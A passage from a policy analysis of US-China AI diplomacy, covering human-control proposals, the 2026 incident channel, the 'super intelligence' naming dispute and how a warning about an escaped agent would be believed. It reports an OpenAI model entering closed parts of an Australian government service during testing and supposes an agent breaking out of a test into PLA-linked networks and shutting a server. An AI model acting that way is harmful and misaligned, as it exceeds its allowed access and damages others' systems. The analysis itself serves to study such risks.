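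Sisson would let only humans decide to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang also wants to stop AI from attacking nuclear command systems by itself. Jiang's other proposals include protection for energy, finance and healthcare, a military hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control".

Jiang's request for a definition points to a weakness in Sisson's rule. Suppose a general approves a cyber campaign in the morning, and an AI system chooses which networks to attack for the rest of the day. One government could say that a human started every attack, and the other that a human started only the first. The parallel glossaries would help negotiators notice the problem, but the governments would still have to agree on an answer.

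Kahl had earlier proposed a stricter promise not to use AI to interfere with nuclear command systems at all, even on a human's orders. That rule would be simpler to understand but probably harder to accept, because each side might want the option of such an attack in a war. No outsider could easily check any of these promises in advance. Neither government had publicly endorsed Sisson's or Jiang's proposals when they appeared.

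In May, CNAS (2026) suggested that American and Chinese officials work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice and extend their talks to AI in conventional weapons.

### Agreements that did not stop incidents

The United States and China already had several agreements of this kind. They set up regular talks on safety at sea in 1998, agreed in 2008 on a telephone link between their defence ministries, and adopted rules for encounters between ships and aircraft in 2014. Horowitz and Scharre note that incidents continued anyway.

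The two countries have also had trouble talking during crises. In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. American diplomats struggled to reach senior Chinese officials by telephone in the first hours. The two countries had no defence telephone link then. They had one by February 2023, but Chinese officials refused to answer their American counterparts' calls when the United States was dealing with what it called a Chinese spy balloon.

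Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, blames the way China makes decisions. She says junior officers cannot speak for the government, and nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which "may take days if not longer". That would be too slow for a cyberattack in which governments have minutes to respond. If she is right, a new hotline won't help unless Chinese leaders decide in advance what an officer may say on it. Even a short message that an operation was unauthorised, or that officials were still investigating, might stop the other side from assuming the worst.

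A smaller problem on the American side is that Chinese officials may not know who can answer their questions. The White House, the State Department and the Department of Defense share the work on military AI, while China's foreign ministry deals with military AI in the same department as nuclear weapons and missiles.

China may also stay silent on purpose, ordering officers not to answer the telephone even when they would normally be allowed to. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled the maritime safety talks it had set up with the United States in 1998. The American and Soviet navies had kept up their yearly reviews through worse disputes.

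One Chinese argument for resisting these measures altogether concerns the American ships and aircraft that patrol close to China's coast. China wants them to leave, but if better rules and hotlines make a collision less likely, the United States has less reason to stop the patrols. On this view, the risk of an accident is useful to China, and the United States is asking China to give it up without offering anything in return.

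The argument is logical, but the only person to die in the 2001 collision was a Chinese pilot, and the patrols continued. The argument is also much weaker for accidents unrelated to patrols. If a Chinese program attacked an American power station by mistake, China would want the United States to believe its explanation quickly. As China sends more ships and drones far from its coast, it will also gain more from rules that protect them.

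Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes a similar point about formal treaties. Both sides have to be open to a deal before anyone can solve verification, and each has to weigh the shared benefits of cooperation against the better result it might get by holding out. The Americans and Chinese who wrote the proposals understand each other's concerns fairly well, but that does not give either government a reason to accept the proposals.

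Measures of this kind can limit the damage even when they fail to prevent a clash. India and China have several agreements on conduct along their disputed border, but their soldiers still fought there in 2020. Horowitz and Scharre report that both sides generally avoided using firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005, and that this probably kept the number of deaths down. Each side could see whether the other was using firearms without trusting it or knowing its plans.

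## The US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Such a warning reveals less than an inspection would, because a government can give it without showing how its AI system works. But the two governments announced the channel in different words, and neither has said publicly what counts as an incident.

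### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes this wording from the American account of the meeting.

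President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), this was probably the first of four meetings with Xi that year. Fudan University (2026) wrote that the summit helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue, but this description is too vague to show what the leaders decided.

US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said this hotline would deal with risks such as AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaping control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026).

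Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel as he left. They also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Both governments promised to hold another exchange on AI in November, but it is unclear whether they did. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, and their governments may count that as the exchange, though it left little time for details because the leaders also discussed tariffs, farm goods, Taiwan and Iran. Neither government appears to have announced a separate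 session. On 24 November, the Chinese news site Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for that month, in a caption to Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) lists only trade issues as unfinished business for that meeting, namely tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce. Neither side appears to have announced any plans for AI at the summit.

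### "Super intelligence" and "AI"

The White House published its account of the September agreement late on a Friday night, and China's State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both in English:

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **The talks** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
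| **Their subject** | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **The channel** | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

The passages are otherwise so similar that officials probably agreed on one text and each side then used its own name for the technology. But the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) also states that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) both attribute this claim to the White House.

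Chinese officials have not acted as if they agreed to it. Two days after the State Council's announcement, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, spoke of an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026) from Xinhua, the state news agency. In November, Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), used the ordinary Chinese term for AI, *rengong zhineng* (人工智能), for Xi's remarks. It used *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), "super intelligence", only when paraphrasing Trump's wish for more cooperation on farm goods, energy and super intelligence.

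Xi may have told Trump that he did not mind the term, without promising that China would use it. Or the White House may have treated a polite reply as consent. There is too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

The American usage comes from Trump, who wrote on social media that he disliked the word "AI" and then proposed the new name. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also used it in a speech to the United Nations in September. But researchers had long used "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. That definition excludes simpler AI, such as a program that recognises lorries in photographs.

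That same month, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Coxon was warning about something the companies had not yet built, while Trump's use of "super intelligence" included AI they had been selling for years.

A Chinese translator cannot avoid the ambiguity, because *chaoji zhineng* is also a common translation of the researchers' term. Suppose a Chinese officer reads that the channel is for "super intelligence incidents". In the technical sense, a stray drone with simple navigation software would not qualify, so the officer would have no reason to expect a call about it. In Trump's sense it could qualify, but that sense is broad enough to include a faulty spam filter.

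Policy statements are open to the same misreading. On 19 November Trump said that he opposed strong regulation that would suppress SI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). If SI means AI in general, he was making a familiar argument against regulating an industry, but if it means machines far more capable than people, he was opposing strong controls on the systems that many researchers fear most.

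For now the danger is small, because American officials explain openly what they mean and their Chinese counterparts know which dialogue they are attending. It could grow if officials who weren't at the talks later apply the agreement, or if a future president returns to the old name and leaves "SI incidents" in the text.

### Human involvement in military decisions

Bessent made the clearest statement about military AI on CNBC the day after the Shenzhen meeting. He said that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

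These are two different promises:

| What an AI system does | If humans must be involved in "any military decisions" | If AI must not act alone in "major military actions" |
|---|---|---|
| Orders spare parts for a warship without asking anyone | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Shoots down incoming missiles after a captain has switched it on | Allowed if switching it on counts as involvement | Probably allowed |
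| Attacks one boat during a drone patrol without asking anyone | Forbidden, unless launching the patrol counts as involvement | Allowed if one boat is not "major" |
| Orders a missile barrage without asking anyone | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Taken literally, the first promise would disrupt ordinary logistics in both armed forces, so neither leader is likely to have meant it that way. Later in the interview, Bessent returned to the narrower version, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That is probably closer to what the leaders discussed, but it is weaker because it covers only the launch and not the later choice of targets.

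Xinhua reported no such understanding. It reported Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it did not mention military decisions. Its list of what the two sides agreed on includes an action plan for stable relations but does not mention AI.

Bessent's account and Xinhua's are consistent. AI that always remains under human control would also be under human control in war, and "control" is a stronger requirement than "involved". But Xi had used nearly the same words in September, so someone who read only the Chinese account would not know that anything new had happened in Shenzhen. China may have left out the military point because Xi had agreed only to a general principle, or because it did not want to discuss its armed forces in public.

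Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The open questions include:

- whether a person is "involved" if they approved each action, watched it, or only switched the system on;
- how large an action must be to count as "major";
- whether "military" covers intelligence agencies, coastguards and cyberattacks on civilian targets;
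- whether the understanding applies to weapons that either country sells abroad;
- whether either government considers itself bound.

The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower and much clearer. It named one decision, and officials on both sides know roughly who makes it. The Shenzhen understanding would also cover firing a nuclear weapon, since that is surely a major military action, but it uses the weaker word "involved" instead of "control".

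Both governments could probably accept Bessent's narrower version without giving up any weapons. Neither the American directive on autonomous weapons nor China's list of unacceptable ones describes a machine that starts a major operation by itself, and commanders have no obvious reason to want one. The understanding may still be worth having, because planners who feared that the other side would let machines run a war now have a small reason to fear it less.

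### Who runs the talks

Economic officials have led the talks on AI. Reuters reported on 4 September, before the New York meeting, that Bessent would lead the American side. He Lifeng is responsible for China's economic and trade relations with the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the September session as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations. According to Wallstreetcn, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry on 8 October when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokeswoman suggested asking the department in charge.

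This arrangement puts AI on the agenda of two officials, Bessent and He, who already meet often about tariffs and have reasons to keep talking. However, a trade dispute could interrupt their discussion of AI, and neither official commands anyone who operates a weapon.

Neither government has said that its armed forces will take part in the AI dialogue. The four Chinese officials Xinhua named as joining Xi in Shenzhen included the foreign minister and He Lifeng, but no military officers. Officers may take part without publicity, and the separate memorandum gives the two armed forces their own channel. But it is unclear which channel a government should use for an incident that involves both AI and weapons, such as a drone that crosses a border because its software failed.

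AI companies have no announced role either. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, was present at the summits in Beijing and Washington, but Nvidia sells chips and would not be the first to learn that another company's model had misbehaved. Whichever company learned first would have to tell its own government before that government could warn the other country's.

### An AI agent in a military network

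The channel would have to handle cases like this hypothetical one. An American company tells an AI agent to look for weaknesses in a simulated computer network, but a set-up mistake gives the agent access to the real internet. On Monday the agent breaks into a Chinese firm that supplies food to the PLA, and from there enters a network that schedules deliveries to a naval base. On Tuesday it shuts down a server, and the company does not read its logs until Wednesday.

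Something like the first part of this has happened. OpenAI said that in June 2026, during internal training and testing, one of its models entered closed parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

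The company would know about the intrusion first, but the agreement is between governments, and neither government has announced that companies must report incidents to it. If the company did tell the Treasury, then before assuring China that the intrusion was an accident, officials there would have to ask the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies whether one of them was responsible. Those agencies might be slow or unwilling to answer.

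In China, the PLA would notice the failed server, but the warning might arrive at a civilian ministry. The warning would help only if it reached the officers deciding how to respond. Nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel at either end.

**At what threshold?** Bessent has spoken of "serious" incidents, and the original American proposal was for incidents that count as national security threats. At least three thresholds are possible:

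| A government sends a warning when an agent ... | When this would happen in the example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| escapes from a test | Wednesday, when the company reads its logs | Many warnings about harmless escapes |
| enters a system in the other country | Soon afterwards, when the company traces the agent's path | Ordinary break-ins at private firms would also count |
| enters a military system or does serious damage | Days later, when investigators learn who owns the network | The PLA may already have responded |

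The American proposal seems closest to the third threshold. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, is closer to the first. It argues that both governments need to know immediately when a model escapes or gets out of control. The commentary is not an official position, but the account had spoken to someone involved in the Chinese negotiations. The two governments could therefore have agreed on a channel while expecting very different numbers of calls.

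Even with the glossaries from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, the US and China could disagree about whether the company lost control of the agent. It did under the Chinese definition, because the agent failed to do what people intended. But under the American definition, the company could argue that it hadn't lost control, because it was able to stop the agent as soon as it checked on it.

A bare assurance that an intrusion was an accident is weak evidence if an attacker would often give it too. To take invented numbers, suppose the PLA has seen 100 intrusions like this one and thinks that 20 were accidents and 80 were attacks. Suppose also that the Americans would call and say "this was an accident" after 18 of the 20 accidents, and would give the same cover story after 48 of the attacks because they lose nothing by calling. Only 18 of the 66 calls would be true, so a Chinese officer who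 received one should think it about 27% likely that the intrusion was an accident, hardly more than the 20% before the call.

A better warning would include details that an attacker would want to hide: how the agent got in, every machine it touched, and which stolen passwords the PLA should cancel. If the Americans would send such a warning after 18 of the accidents but only 4 of the attacks, the officer should put the chance of an accident at about 82%. An early warning is also convincing, because an attacker would be unlikely to tell the PLA about a break-in it had not yet noticed. A warning on Monday would therefore be much easier to believe than one on Wednesday.

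Convincing details also have a drawback for the sender. If the United States explained how the agent broke in, China would learn what the American model can do, and perhaps how to make a Chinese model do the same. The warning should calm China by showing that nobody meant to attack, but revealing the capability might make China hurry to match it.

Once China expects a detailed warning after nearly every accident, it will also read silence as a sign of an attack. In the example, the Americans would send no such warning after 2 accidents and 76 attacks, so an officer who heard nothing should put the chance of an accident below 3%. But on Tuesday the PLA would have heard nothing because the company had not yet read its logs. A channel that both sides trust but use slowly could therefore make an accident look more like an attack than it would have with no channel.

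For some incidents, it would be unclear which government should send the warning. Bessent described each government warning the other about its own country's models. But anyone can download a Chinese model such as DeepSeek's R1, so a criminal in a third country could use one to enter an American military network. China would probably not know about the intrusion, and might refuse responsibility for reporting it. Bessent also said in November that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, so such a case may arise soon.

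### The case for the channel, and the doubts

Bessent defended the proposal as a move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. That describes the aim well but overstates what the channel would do. Each country would learn about certain accidents after they happened, but not what the other is building.

Lonergan makes a more modest case for the agreement, judging it as a confidence-building measure that might reduce the risk of accidental escalation. It is not arms control, because it does not restrain either country's AI or change the balance of power between them, and it has no means of enforcement or verification. Both countries have some reason to want to reduce the risk of escalation. In 2021 China warned in an official paper that military AI could lead to "the deepening of strategic miscalculation", and both governments worry about how AI systems might affect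 decisions on nuclear weapons.

Yuyuan Tantian adds that without incident reports, there is no record to show how the risks are changing. Even a channel that did nothing in a crisis could give both governments a shared list of cases. Officials who argue about whether a particular case was serious may learn more about each other's standards than they would by exchanging definitions. Yuyuan Tantian also wanted the November talks to settle which incidents count, how quickly a government must report them, what it must share, and what happens if it does not report.

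Others doubt that the two countries are ready. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that they still lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought they might begin by exchanging non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder this. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want the two governments to make a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular talks would help in the naval base case, because officials who had rehearsed such a case would know whom to call and what the other side would need to hear.

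In September, Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" that served China, while Chinese state-backed media called similar warnings from Anthropic's Dario Amodei fearmongering that served the United States. A government that suspects that AI warnings are a trick may also doubt a call about an escaped AI agent. Both sides softened their language within weeks, and by November Trump said that he and Xi favoured at least minimal guardrails, though they had not discussed what those would be.

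Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has a different worry. He supports dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control". This is a weak objection to the channel itself, since a telephone call about an accident doesn't impose rules on anyone, but it is more serious as a prediction of what the channel could lead to. To make the channel work, the two governments would need a common definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting it. Yuyuan Tantian would add consequences for a government that fails to report, and would bring in more countries. An American official who opposes international rules could reasonably want to stop partway through these steps.

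China wants to go further. Guo said that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, and presented the talks with the United States as one contribution to that work. According to Stan, the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI at all. The two countries can run an alert line together despite this disagreement, as long as neither expects the line to lead to the kind of governance it prefers.

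The lack of verification matters less for an incident channel than it would for an agreement to limit weapons. Hiding a missile can give a state an advantage over a rival that keeps to the limit, while hiding an accident mostly leaves the rival as ignorant as before. But the Shenzhen understanding is a promise about behaviour, and the channel cannot check it. If a Chinese AI system selected an American ship as a target and an officer signed the order to attack a second later, China could say that a human had been involved, and nothing in the announced agreements would help the United States find out how much the officer had known.
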